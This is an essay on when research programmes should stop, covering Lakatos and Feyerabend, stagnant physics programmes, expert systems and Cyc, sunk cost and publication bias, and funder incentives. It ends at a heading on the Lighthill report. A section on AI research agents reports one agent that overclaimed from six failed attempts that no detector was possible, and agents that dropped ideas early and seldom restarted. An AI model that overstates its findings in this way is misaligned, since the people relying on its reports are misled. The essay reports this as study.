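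Musgrave's criticism is correct about the test itself. A team can review its record, find three repairs and no new predictions, and carry on without breaking any of Lakatos's rules. The test requires only that the team assess its record honestly. It becomes a stopping rule when somebody decides in advance what will follow from a bad result. After its second version, the imaginary team could have agreed in writing that four members would leave if the next two changes were also repairs.

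Honest records are still worth keeping. They give a funder a reason to prefer one laboratory over the other, which four null scores from each would not. Writing down a prediction before each test also takes a team very little effort.

Lakatos also offered an indirect time limit. He thought the objective reason to reject a programme comes from a rival that explains its past successes and goes on to do better, and he saw no use in setting a limit in the abstract, such as the thirtieth degenerating version. In Motterlini's dialogue, Lakatos suggests that once such a rival appears, the scientific community should give it most, but not all, of its resources. He admits that this relies on an unprovable assumption, that a programme's past progress is some guide to its future. Feyerabend was right that this assumption does not follow from logic alone, but any funder who considers a track record makes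 it.

Another argument in the dialogue is that nobody in the history of physics has reversed the decline of a badly degenerating programme when a progressive alternative was available. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because physicists who abandon a programme give it no chance to recover, and a historian can always say that a programme that did recover had not been degenerating badly enough. Outside physics, Urbach judged the programme that explained differences in IQ by environment to be degenerating, and thirteen years later it overtook its rival.

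According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos boasts in his surviving letters about what he would do to Feyerabend's argument but gives no developed answer to it. The Encyclopedia still treats the problem as open.

The theory of optimal stopping gives a partial answer for someone with a budget, who should stop when the next year of work costs more than it can be expected to return. Feyerabend was right that any limit will end some programmes that would have recovered. In the worked example with a belief threshold of 0.1, the team stops after 8.8 years, although one in ten such approaches would eventually have succeeded. A funder who never stopped anything would avoid ending such programmes, but would have no money left to start new ones.

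### When there is no rival

Lakatos's indirect time limit depends on having a better programme for comparison. Some readers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking, have taken him to mean that scientists should never abandon a theory until a better one exists. He came close to saying this in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968), where he wrote that the planets' elliptical orbits may have refuted Descartes's theory that a whirling fluid carries them round the sun, but "only Newton's theory made us reject it". He concluded that refutation is not a sufficient reason to eliminate a theory.

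According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos probably did not mean as a general rule that scientists should keep a programme until they have a better one. He seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism even without a progressive theory of the fate of capitalism to replace it. He clearly held that scientists should not abandon a progressive programme unless they have a better one. He also believed that scientific communities seldom abandon any programme without a replacement, but this is a claim about what they do. The general rule would have committed him to saying that it is better to accept a theory with every sign of being false than to admit ignorance.

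Whether a theory has a rival matters more for some decisions than for others. Astronomers needed some theory to calculate the positions of the planets, and it would have been foolish to stop using Newton's, which was by far the best available despite its error on Mercury's orbit. But a funder also has to consider researchers working on other questions who want the same money, even if nobody else is working on this one. The lack of a rival is therefore a reason to keep using a theory, and sometimes to keep believing it, but only a weak reason to fund another year of work on it when attempts to improve it have been failing.

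If every approach to a question has failed, that may be a reason to stop, because the question may be badly posed or it may be too early to answer it.

### Stagnant programmes

The distinction between progressive and degenerating seems to leave out programmes whose predictions nobody can test. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) proposes a neutral third category for them. A stagnant programme has produced too little evidence for anyone to say yet whether it is succeeding or failing. The paper's main examples come from fundamental physics.

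Since the 1970s physicists have proposed more than a hundred theories that go beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, and experiments have confirmed none of them. Present accelerators reach energies of about 10,000 GeV, but some of the proposed particles would appear only at around a million billion GeV. The planned Future Circular Collider, with a budget of about $20 billion, might reach 100,000 GeV in some forty years. Despite these limits, Branahl regards the branches whose predictions experiments have already excluded, such as many versions of supersymmetry, as degenerating.

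He gives four criteria, and a programme has to meet all of them:

| Criterion | What it requires | Does the imaginary team meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure theorising | The theory is still developing, but nobody has confirmed a prediction for longer than people in the field think acceptable | No, because it tests a new version every year |
| Singularity | No competing programme is making progress | No, because ordinary models with saved notes keep improving |
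| Benign epistemic limits | Something outside the researchers' control, such as the reach of instruments, prevents the test | No |
| Scientific value | The question is too important to abandon | Perhaps |

Branahl relaxes the singularity criterion for fields in which several programmes are stuck for the same reason, such as string theory and loop quantum gravity, which both try to reconcile gravity with quantum theory. He sets no figure for how long is too long, because "Whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins" and because the figure varies between disciplines.

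The criterion of benign limits is the most useful of the four for deciding whether to stop a programme. It separates a programme whose tests have come back negative from one whose tests nobody can run. Repeated null results should lower belief in the hard core, but a test that nobody has run should leave that belief unchanged. The criterion also requires a team to identify what is blocking its tests, as it would have to do for a shared obstacle.

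The criterion of scientific value is much less helpful, because Branahl counts financial support and large numbers of active researchers as signs of value. A funder who relied on these signs would keep paying because she had already paid. The idea of a benign limit is also a problem, because Branahl writes as if a stagnant programme's approach were sound and only its circumstances were at fault, but nobody can know that a theory is sound while it can't be tested.

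He says researchers in a stagnant programme may continue, or pause without damaging its reputation, while funders should "watch and wait" before paying for very large projects. The advice to funders is sensible. The advice to researchers suits theorists better than a team that needs expensive equipment, which should usually shelve the programme until someone removes the limit holding it back.

Teams can also abuse this category, since any team would rather call its programme "stagnant" than "degenerating". The third criterion protects well against this. The imaginary team ran all four of its tests, and the results were negative.

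## Expert systems and Cyc: the test applied to symbolic AI

Researchers in symbolic AI tried to build intelligent machines from explicit facts and rules. They published forecasts from the 1960s onwards, so an assessor can list the field's predictions and repairs as she would for the two imaginary laboratories. Most of the field had moved to other methods by the early 1990s, but one project, Cyc, has continued for four decades.

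### How an expert system works

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, written as if-then rules, to the facts of a case. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, works out which rules apply. Suppose a small system for diagnosing cars has three rules:

1. If the headlights are dim and the engine turns over slowly, the battery is weak.
2. If the battery is weak and more than five years old, it is worn out.
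3. If the battery is worn out, the garage should replace it.

A mechanic enters three facts: the headlights are dim, the engine turns over slowly and the battery is six years old. Rule 1 fits, so the inference engine adds "the battery is weak" to the facts. Rule 2 now fits, and then rule 3 does. This is forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as replacing the battery, and works back through the rules to find which facts the mechanic needs to enter.

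The system's builders can add a rule without rewriting the inference engine, and the system can justify its advice by listing the rules it used. But if mud is covering the headlights and thick oil is slowing the car's engine, the system will still recommend a new battery, because nobody gave it a rule about mud or oil.

Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, says the basic assumption of symbolic AI is that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols according to formal rules. By the 1970s researchers had decided that a program also needs a great deal of knowledge, so the hard core became the claim that intelligence comes from explicitly encoded knowledge. The narrow version of this claim is that encoded rules are enough for expert performance on a limited task, and the broad version is that they are enough for general intelligence.

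### MYCIN and XCON

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared it with human doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, two less experienced doctors and a medical student each recommended drugs from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment the patients' own doctors had given. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the ten sets of recommendations without knowing who had made them or that one source was a computer program.

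The eight raters found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable. The average was 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection, while the student failed to in three cases. But the best Stanford specialist scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so these ten cases are evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, not that it was better. The raters also disagreed with each other. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, four of the eight would have prescribed exactly what it did.

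The narrow version did well in industry too. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers made to order, and customers often chose parts that would not work together or left out essential ones. DEC's technical editors checked each order by hand, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON, an expert system for the job, which DEC received in 1980.

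According to Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, XCON had about 750 rules when it was delivered, 1,000 about a year later and 2,500 by the mid-1980s. By 1987 it had 6,200. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. DEC later claimed savings of more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

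Rules added to an expert system may extend what it covers rather than repair its faults. In 1980 XCON could configure only some of its orders, but by the time Polit wrote, it handled every VAX-11 computer that DEC made in the United States, along with some other machines. The greater burden was that about half the rules changed every year as DEC changed its products, and XCON could not learn the changes itself. Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The engineers who first took over XCON did not know the language it used, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. DEC then set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train their successors.

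By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, well below the savings. Few other companies had a problem expensive enough to justify such a team.

### Commercial and scientific failure

The expert systems industry collapsed within a few years. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, found that a market once forecast at $4 billion turned out to be about a tenth of that size. The software companies mostly sold "shells", inference engines without rules. Customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their trade, because acquiring that knowledge was the main expense.

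Other companies sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the language researchers used for most AI software. Cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook them. This is not evidence for or against the hard core, since expert systems ran on the new machines too.

Gill's survey is more informative because it followed the systems themselves. Most fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Gill attributes the failures mainly to management problems rather than missed technical or economic goals. Users did not accept the systems, developers left, or the company's priorities shifted. Expert Systems Strategies, a trade newsletter, reported that companies using the systems were growing more confident and had found that the technology worked. The newsletter had an interest in reporting good news, but Gill's findings are broadly consistent with its account.

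Bad management cannot be the whole explanation, though. Communications of the ACM compares expert systems with relational databases, which university and industrial laboratories developed at about the same time and start-ups also sold. The database companies thrived. Companies that bought expert systems to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain the systems.

This cost was partly a scientific problem. To extract knowledge, an engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote some rules, ran them on test cases, traced the mistakes and went back to the specialist. The work was slow. The finished system was unreliable at the edge of its subject and could not learn. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised symbolic AI since the 1960s, thought interviews could never capture expertise. *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) illustrates this with a learner driver, who follows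 rules such as changing gear at ten miles an hour, and an experienced driver, who no longer uses rules. Asking the experienced driver for her rules therefore yields a program that drives like a beginner.

MYCIN is evidence against this as a general claim, because its rules came from specialists and it performed as well as they did. Dreyfus replied that MYCIN worked only because its subject was self-contained enough not to require common sense. If so, its success supports the narrow version of the hard core but provides almost no evidence for the broad one.

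### Cyc

Douglas Lenat agreed that expert systems lacked common sense, and in 1984 he began Cyc to supply it. The project started at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of American companies. Lenat (1995) describes Cyc as an expert system whose subject is all everyday objects and actions. It contains facts too obvious to print, for example that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

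Lenat predicted that once people had entered enough of this knowledge by hand, Cyc would learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. In 1986 he estimated that the work would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. In a television programme a few years later he gave the project a 60% chance of success.

Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. (The figures of 400 researchers and more than $500 million that Communications of the ACM gives for Cyc probably describe the whole of MCC, where Lenat had a few dozen people.)

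When MCC began to fail in 1994, Cyc moved to a private company, Cycorp. Its users have included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. In one example from MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Cyc learned from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, inferred that they knew each other, and flagged possible insider dealing. Lenat wanted Cyc to make this kind of inference. But the company selling Cyc still interviewed specialists and reviewed documents to prepare it for each customer, much as the builders of expert systems had done thirty years earlier.

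Lenat died in 2023. In one of his last papers, written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he argued for building a system like Cyc into large language models. In his tribute *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus (2023) calls Cyc "awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation". Cycorp continued to develop and license Cyc after Lenat's death.

### When somebody could have set a stopping condition

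The obvious date for a test was the mid-1990s, when the original ten-year plan was due to end. Lenat had already said which result mattered, and MCC could have tested for it by having an outside judge give Cyc a hundred unseen newspaper articles and count the correct facts it added without help. Cyc would almost certainly have failed, since people were still entering its knowledge two decades later.

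Conditions on size or effort would have been much less useful. Cyc had about 24 million rules and assertions by 2017, nearly a hundred times Lenat's minimum estimate, although he may have counted them differently in 1986. A condition requiring only growth in the knowledge base would have let the project continue indefinitely. A limit on effort would have stopped it eventually, but Cyc did not reach the 2,000 person-years in Lenat's higher estimate until around 2017.

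MCC could also have set a condition for the late 1980s by testing the hardest parts early. These were reading and finding relevant facts quickly. Entering facts was the easier part, like the pedestal in Teller's story. Lenat knew that searches slow down as a program acquires more knowledge, but he planned to wait until Cyc was finding useful analogies inefficiently and then study how people narrow the search. The team could instead have encoded one subject densely, such as restaurants, and tested whether Cyc could read about it. Lenat could have objected that even a restaurant review draws on knowledge of almost everything else. He had made a similar point about a Wall Street Journal report in which every line depended on metaphors. The objection is fair, but it means that nobody could have tested his forecast until most of the money had been spent.

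Lenat's own estimate of 60% implies that belief in his idea should have fallen quickly. Suppose it combined a 75% chance that the idea was right with an 80% chance that a right idea would succeed within ten years. After ten years without success, the probability that the idea was right drops to 38%. If the same 80% chance applies to each later decade, the probability is 11% after twenty years and about 2% after thirty. Lenat might have replied that ten years was too short, but a slower project would have been worth less for each year of work.

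### Dreyfus's verdict

In 1992, with Cyc still under way, Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, called symbolic AI a "paradigm case" of a degenerating research programme and credited the idea to Lakatos. His definition was rather different from Lakatos's, however. He meant a programme that succeeds in a limited area, meets phenomena that resist its methods, stagnates, and loses its researchers when a better alternative appears. By Lakatos's own test of new predictions, the main changes look like this:

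| Period | Approach, and the reason for it | New prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Programs reason with general rules (the starting point) | By 1985 computers will do any task a person can | False |
| Around 1970 | General search met too many possibilities, so researchers used "microworlds", such as a simulated table of blocks | The techniques will extend to larger worlds | False |
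| 1970s | Programs lacked knowledge, so researchers encoded specialists' rules | A few hundred rules will match a specialist on a narrow task | True for MYCIN, though XCON needed thousands |
| 1983 | Hardware seemed to be the limit, so DARPA paid for faster computers | Existing methods will then work in military systems such as self-driving vehicles | Mostly false; DARPA dropped its vehicle project in 1987 |
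| 1984 | Expert systems lacked common sense, so Lenat encoded everyday knowledge | Cyc will learn by reading | False |
| Later work on Cyc | Searches slow down as knowledge grows, so add rules about which knowledge to use | None | |

By Lakatos's criteria, Dreyfus's judgement of symbolic AI came a few years early. The programme kept producing bold predictions until 1984, and one of them came true. Lakatos required only occasional confirmation, so the programme was still progressive in 1979, when MYCIN's results were new. By 1992 it had gone more than a decade without another major success, but its most important remaining prediction, Cyc's, was not yet due.

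Dreyfus partly recognised this. He wrote that critics could dismiss his verdict as a report on fashion unless he could show that Cyc was doomed. His strongest argument was that a person who knows more about a situation finds the relevant facts more easily, while a program with more facts takes longer to find them. Lenat's remedy, more rules about which facts to use, would only give the program more to search. Dreyfus also doubted that anyone could write common sense down. In one of his examples, Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, and Penny warns her that Jack already has one and "will make you take it back". A four-year-old knows that "it" is the new kite. A rule that nobody wants two of the same thing would help, but it is false of marbles and cookies, and there are exceptions to those exceptions.

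He predicted that the dream of building general intelligence from facts and rules would be over by the end of the century, and for most researchers it was. His reasons have held up less well. He thought that understanding such sentences depended on feelings and a body, but language models now handle them after learning from text alone. Lenat was right that understanding takes an enormous amount of knowledge and that a machine could get it by reading, but wrong that people had to write down the first few million facts.

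### What survived

Defenders of symbolic AI can object that the table treats the field as a single programme, and that a different choice of entries would give a different verdict. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?* (Strom and Darden, 1996) reviews the question over twenty pages in the field's leading journal. The objection has some merit because many of the methods outlived the larger ambition. Senator traces rule-based processing into Oracle and other database systems, and notes that the software of one failed expert systems company influenced CLIPS, a rule language from NASA. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc before joining Google, credits it with techniques for organising hierarchies and representing context that most people now use without knowing it.

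Planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal, remain useful where people can list the possible actions and their effects. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a mathematical proof against fixed logical rules. Researchers now combine proof assistants with language models, which generate proofs for the assistants to check.

These combinations are good evidence that formal rules are useful, but they don't support the broad version of the hard core, because the learned model supplies most of the knowledge and the rules catch its mistakes. Lenat's proposal to join Cyc to a language model would have given hand-written knowledge a larger role, and it is still worth testing. It should be judged on whether the combined system beats a language model alone, not on Cyc's forty-year history.

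### Which parts stopped, and when

The business of selling shells and Lisp machines ended at about the right time, because customers had cheaper or better alternatives. Research on expert systems as a separate subject faded around 1990, which was also about the right time. MYCIN and XCON had already shown that expert systems could work in narrow domains. The main remaining problem was how to acquire knowledge without interviewing experts, and researchers were starting to tackle that with machine learning.

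The broad version is harder to judge. Most researchers gave it up in the early 1990s, before Cyc's forecast had failed. That was defensible, since the forecast would be tested whether or not they stayed, and a second team entering the same everyday facts would have added little. MCC's support for Cyc ended in 1994, close to the date a good stopping condition would have set, but it ended because the consortium was collapsing, not because anyone had tested whether Cyc could read.

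Cycorp then had paying customers, so it could reasonably carry on as a business. As a route to general intelligence, the project deserved at most one more fixed-term extension, ending with a reading test. Other researchers also learned less from the long continuation than they should have, because Cyc was proprietary and hard for outsiders to examine. In his last year Lenat worked with Marcus on a detailed account of what had succeeded, what had failed and what he would have done differently. They had written nearly 40,000 words when he died, but the account was never finished.

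## Why researchers and funders stop at the wrong time

Cyc continued for decades after its main forecast failed, while DARPA ended its speech understanding programme soon after the researchers met every target. Stopping conditions written in advance might have helped in both cases, but the person who has to act on them often has spent years on the work, depends on it for a career, or cannot see how the researchers are using the money.

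### Sunk cost and escalation of commitment

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and cannot get back. The sunk cost fallacy is continuing with something because of that spending, when only future costs and benefits should count. Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action, particularly one they chose themselves.

The psychologist Barry Staw introduced escalation of commitment in a 1976 experiment. Business students played an executive at a struggling company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million of extra research money, and others learned that somebody else had chosen. All of them then saw five more years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation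 Bias*, report that students who had made the first choice gave their division 64.8% of the new money if it had done badly, but only 46.0% if it had done well. The difference was smaller among students who had not made the choice.

This is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks, because the students did not have enough information to tell which division was the better investment and could have defended either decision, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. The result has also been hard to repeat. The same researchers ran seven comparisons with 365 students, replacing research with advertising or product design. In five of them, students gave slightly less money to a failing choice than to a successful one, and the other two differences could easily have been due to chance. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave Staw's own scenario to another 365 people,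 who put more money into whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen, in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021), found that people react differently to bad news when it means a financial loss and they made the original investment. Escalation may therefore depend on conditions that Staw's scenario does not reliably create.

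The evidence that people dislike wasting what they have spent is somewhat better. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes an experiment in which people bought season tickets for a university theatre at $15, or at a random discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. In the second half there was no significant difference. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the early difference was significant only on a test that assumed its direction in advance.

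Their questionnaire results were much stronger. Students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar could not detect. When the work was 90% complete, another firm began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money. When the airline had spent nothing and an employee proposed spending its last $1 million on such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed.

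Arkes and Blumer then asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Students told of the earlier spending put it at 41%, and the others at 34%. A team that has spent a lot may therefore use an inflated probability in an otherwise sound calculation of when to stop. In a separate question about two ski trips, roughly a third of students chose the trip they expected to enjoy less because it had cost more, whether or not they had studied economics.

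*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports a later experiment in which people worked to earn a lottery ticket and were then offered a plainly better one in exchange, yet 23% kept the worse ticket. The researchers attribute about a third of this to people's general tendency to overvalue what they already own. Białek and his co-authors mention other experiments that found no sunk cost effect, or the reverse effect, when people made real choices instead of imagined ones.

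### When past work is a good reason to continue

A team that ignores sunk costs should sometimes finish a project that was not worth starting. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 40% chance of paying 15. Its expected return is 6, so nobody should start it. But if a team has already spent 9 and the chance is still 40%, finishing costs only 1 more for the same expected return of 6, so the team should finish.

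The airline experiment does not fully separate this good reason from the fallacy, because students in the first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while those in the second could get only a $1 million plane for that money. When Arkes and Blumer changed the second question to a $10 million plane costing $10 million, 10 of 60 students again agreed, but they never offered anyone a $10 million plane for $1 million with nothing already spent. Some of the 41 students who chose to finish may have reasoned well, although a plane that is slower and more expensive than its rival might not be worth even $1 million.

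Past work can also leave a team with skills, code and data that make its next attempt cheaper or more likely to succeed. These are legitimate reasons to continue only if they help the old programme more than the alternative. The imaginary team's skill at training language models would be just as useful on other work, so it is not a reason to build a fifth version. Its software for choosing which weights to change might be a reason, because it may be less useful elsewhere.

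A team deciding whether to build a fifth version can imagine that a new group was given its equipment, code and skills today. If that group would not choose to build it, the team probably wants to continue because of what it has spent.

### The cost of changing fields

A researcher may have good personal reasons to stay with a failing programme. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025, Nature) examined about 26 million papers and 1.8 million patents. It measured how far each paper moved from its author's recent work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited in the previous three years. Papers closest to the author's earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field about 7% of the time, compared with about 2% for those furthest away. This penalty for changing direction appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

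Hill and colleagues tested whether the penalty arises because people who change fields are less successful to begin with. They looked at researchers pushed into new work by outside events, such as the retraction of a paper they relied on, and at those who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic. The penalty appeared in both groups. Citations are an imperfect measure, though, since a newcomer may receive fewer of them for equally good work.

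In the worked example of the four-number model, a team whose other work is worth 1 a year should stop after 5.5 years. If moving would halve the value of that work to the researchers, their own best stopping time is 6.9 years. A funder should count this loss too, and accept the longer time, if the researchers would lose expertise by moving. If they would lose only reputation, they will stay 1.4 years longer than the funder would like.

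The penalty for leaving also makes a field's size misleading. Students and funders often assume that an approach with many active researchers is promising, but some of those researchers may have stayed to avoid the penalty, and their private doubts do not appear in the published record.

### Null results that nobody writes up

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, followed 221 studies that a programme called Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences had run for researchers. Reviewers had approved every proposal, and the programme kept a list of them all, so the researchers could also trace the studies that were never published. About 60% of studies with strong results were published, compared with about 20% of those with null results.

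Most of this gap arose before researchers submitted anything to a journal. They left about 65% of the null results unwritten but wrote up nearly all the strong ones. When Franco and colleagues asked why, 15 of the 26 researchers who gave a detailed answer said they had dropped the study because they thought null results could not be published, though some had found the result interesting. They may well have learned this from journals, but editors cannot close the gap unless researchers submit their null results.

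The missing results lead other teams to start work that has already failed elsewhere. Suppose five laboratories each test the imaginary team's central idea once, and all five fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that the idea is right falls from 20% to about 4%. But if only one of the five publishes, a sixth laboratory sees a single failure and puts the probability at 15%. Knowing about publication bias does not solve the problem, because the sixth laboratory still does not know how many others have tried.

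### AI agents that repaired but did not restart

AI agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task using tools such as a web browser. They have no careers to protect, so their mistakes about stopping must have other causes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus separate computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

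One question concerned personas, the characters a language model can adopt. The agent planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours, when a quick test gave encouraging results. The paper scored 2, a rejection.

The other question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for, in the case of models that work with tables. The agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours remaining. It then argued that no such detector could work and spent the rest of the time on a paper saying so. AI reviewers gave the paper a "Weak Reject" in each of ten rounds. The agent responded by adding checks and qualifications, and the final score was 1. Viet Nguyen, the human author who graded it, called the step from a few failed signals to none being possible "a huge leap".

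The agents therefore made both kinds of mistake. They dropped their ambitious ideas too early, after small tests that could not have detected success, and then spent too long on the weak idea that remained. In the second case, six failures on similar artificial data were weak evidence about whether a detector was possible. Both agents could have started again with a fresh copy of the model that had no information about the failed approaches, but they rarely did. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

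Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged this. The agents had to write a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. No human researcher attempted either question under the same limits, so it is plausible but untested that one would have changed course sooner.

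The group later repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software that made the agent resume whenever it stopped early. This agent used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on switching between hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. It did find real data to work with, but again produced an underpowered study with no new contribution. This makes it less likely that the original software caused the earlier failure, though it is only one more run, and developers have released stronger models since.

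Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, tested a wider range of models on 82 short research tasks. One category covers independent judgement, including recognising a dead end and disagreeing with a mistaken instruction. The best combinations of model and software passed 76.9% of the tasks in this category and the worst passed 46.2%. The scores combine the ability to stop with other skills, but they suggest that this ability varies a good deal between systems.

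### Funders who cannot see the work

Funders, by contrast, may have reason to stop too early. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) studies a funder who pays for an uncertain project but cannot observe how the researcher uses the money. If a year passes without success, the funder cannot tell whether the idea is bad or the researcher was working on something else.

A simplified version of their argument uses the earlier notation. The team receives c a year and could spend it on something it prefers, such as a side project. To make the team work on the agreed project, the funder has to promise it a share S of the prize that is worth at least as much:

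p × λ × S ≥ c

The funder keeps the rest of the prize and must also cover the cost:

p × λ × (R − S) ≥ c

Adding the two conditions gives p × λ × R ≥ 2c, so the belief threshold becomes:

p* = 2c ÷ (λR)

Funding stops at twice the threshold for a team that pays for its own work. In the worked example, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and funding ends after 5.5 years instead of 8.8. The chance that a feasible approach will succeed before the money stops falls from 89% to 75%. The team needs an even larger share in the early years, because if it diverts a year's money, it still has an untested idea and more funding to come, while the funder has become more pessimistic.

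The model assumes that diverted money is worth its full value to the team, which is too harsh for most researchers. If it is worth half that, the threshold is 0.15 and funding lasts 6.9 years. Scientists on public grants also rarely receive a share of the prize, though reputation plays a similar part. Bergemann and Hege found that funding ends too early even when the funder can see how the team spends the money, because the two sides cannot commit to later terms. Better monitoring would therefore not solve the problem.

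### Tolerating failure and managing it

One response is to give researchers more time. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, appoints biomedical scientists for five years and lets them change projects freely. It usually renews them at least once, and gradually reduces their funding if it does not. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are shorter and pay for a particular project. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 HHMI scientists with similar scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants.

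The HHMI scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the most cited 1% as one would expect from their earlier records and the comparison group's results. They also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking larger risks. But HHMI did not choose its scientists at random. The economists adjusted for past achievement, but HHMI may have spotted promise that the records did not show. It also gave its scientists more money and prestige, so the long terms may not explain the whole difference.

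HHMI's long-term funding probably discourages scientists from persisting with bad ideas, because they keep their positions when they drop a project. A scientist whose salary depends on one project has a strong reason to find it promising.

The US energy research agency ARPA-E manages its projects much more closely. Its programme directors review progress every quarter against agreed milestones, and they can rewrite the milestones, change the budget or end the project early. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know When to Fold 'Em*, used the agency's internal records and found that directors were more likely to cut time or money from projects that reviews showed were performing poorly. This is good evidence that a public funder can stop work before a grant runs out, but not that the directors stopped the right projects, because nobody continued the cancelled ones for comparison.

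A funder could combine HHMI's patience with scientists and ARPA-E's strictness with projects by guaranteeing people's salaries for five years while reviewing their projects every few months.

### The ALPAC report on machine translation

In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a few dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. One of the project's leaders predicted useful translation within about five years. US agencies spent roughly $20 million on machine translation over the next decade. In 1964 they asked for advice from the National Academy of Sciences, which set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Several members knew the subject well, including David Hays, who had led machine translation research at the RAND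 Corporation, and Anthony Oettinger, who had worked on it at Harvard before losing faith in it.

The committee's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, compared machine translation with human translation. It found no shortage of human translators. Correcting a machine's output could cost more than ordinary translation, and people who read the uncorrected output read more slowly and understood less. The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, along with practical aids for human translators.

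American funding for machine translation almost disappeared for more than a decade. Computational linguistics did not receive the support the committee had wanted, so funders in effect adopted only the negative half of its advice. Work continued on a smaller scale. The US Air Force began using a commercial system, Systran, in 1970, and from 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts, whose limited vocabulary suited it. In the late 1980s IBM researchers began estimating translations statistically from millions of words of Canadian parliamentary debates, which existed in both English and French. Neural networks overtook that method in the 2010s, and language models now translate routinely.

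The committee was right about the systems it tested. It asked whether they could meet the US government's need for translation, mostly from Russian, more cheaply than people could. That is a good test for a buyer, but a research funder also has to consider what later systems might be worth, and to whom. Even so, the methods that eventually succeeded needed far more computing and translated text than anyone had in 1966, so another ten years of hand-written rules would probably not have produced them. The greater loss was the trained people who left the field, and funding the linguistics would have kept more of them.

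### The Lighthill report on British AI

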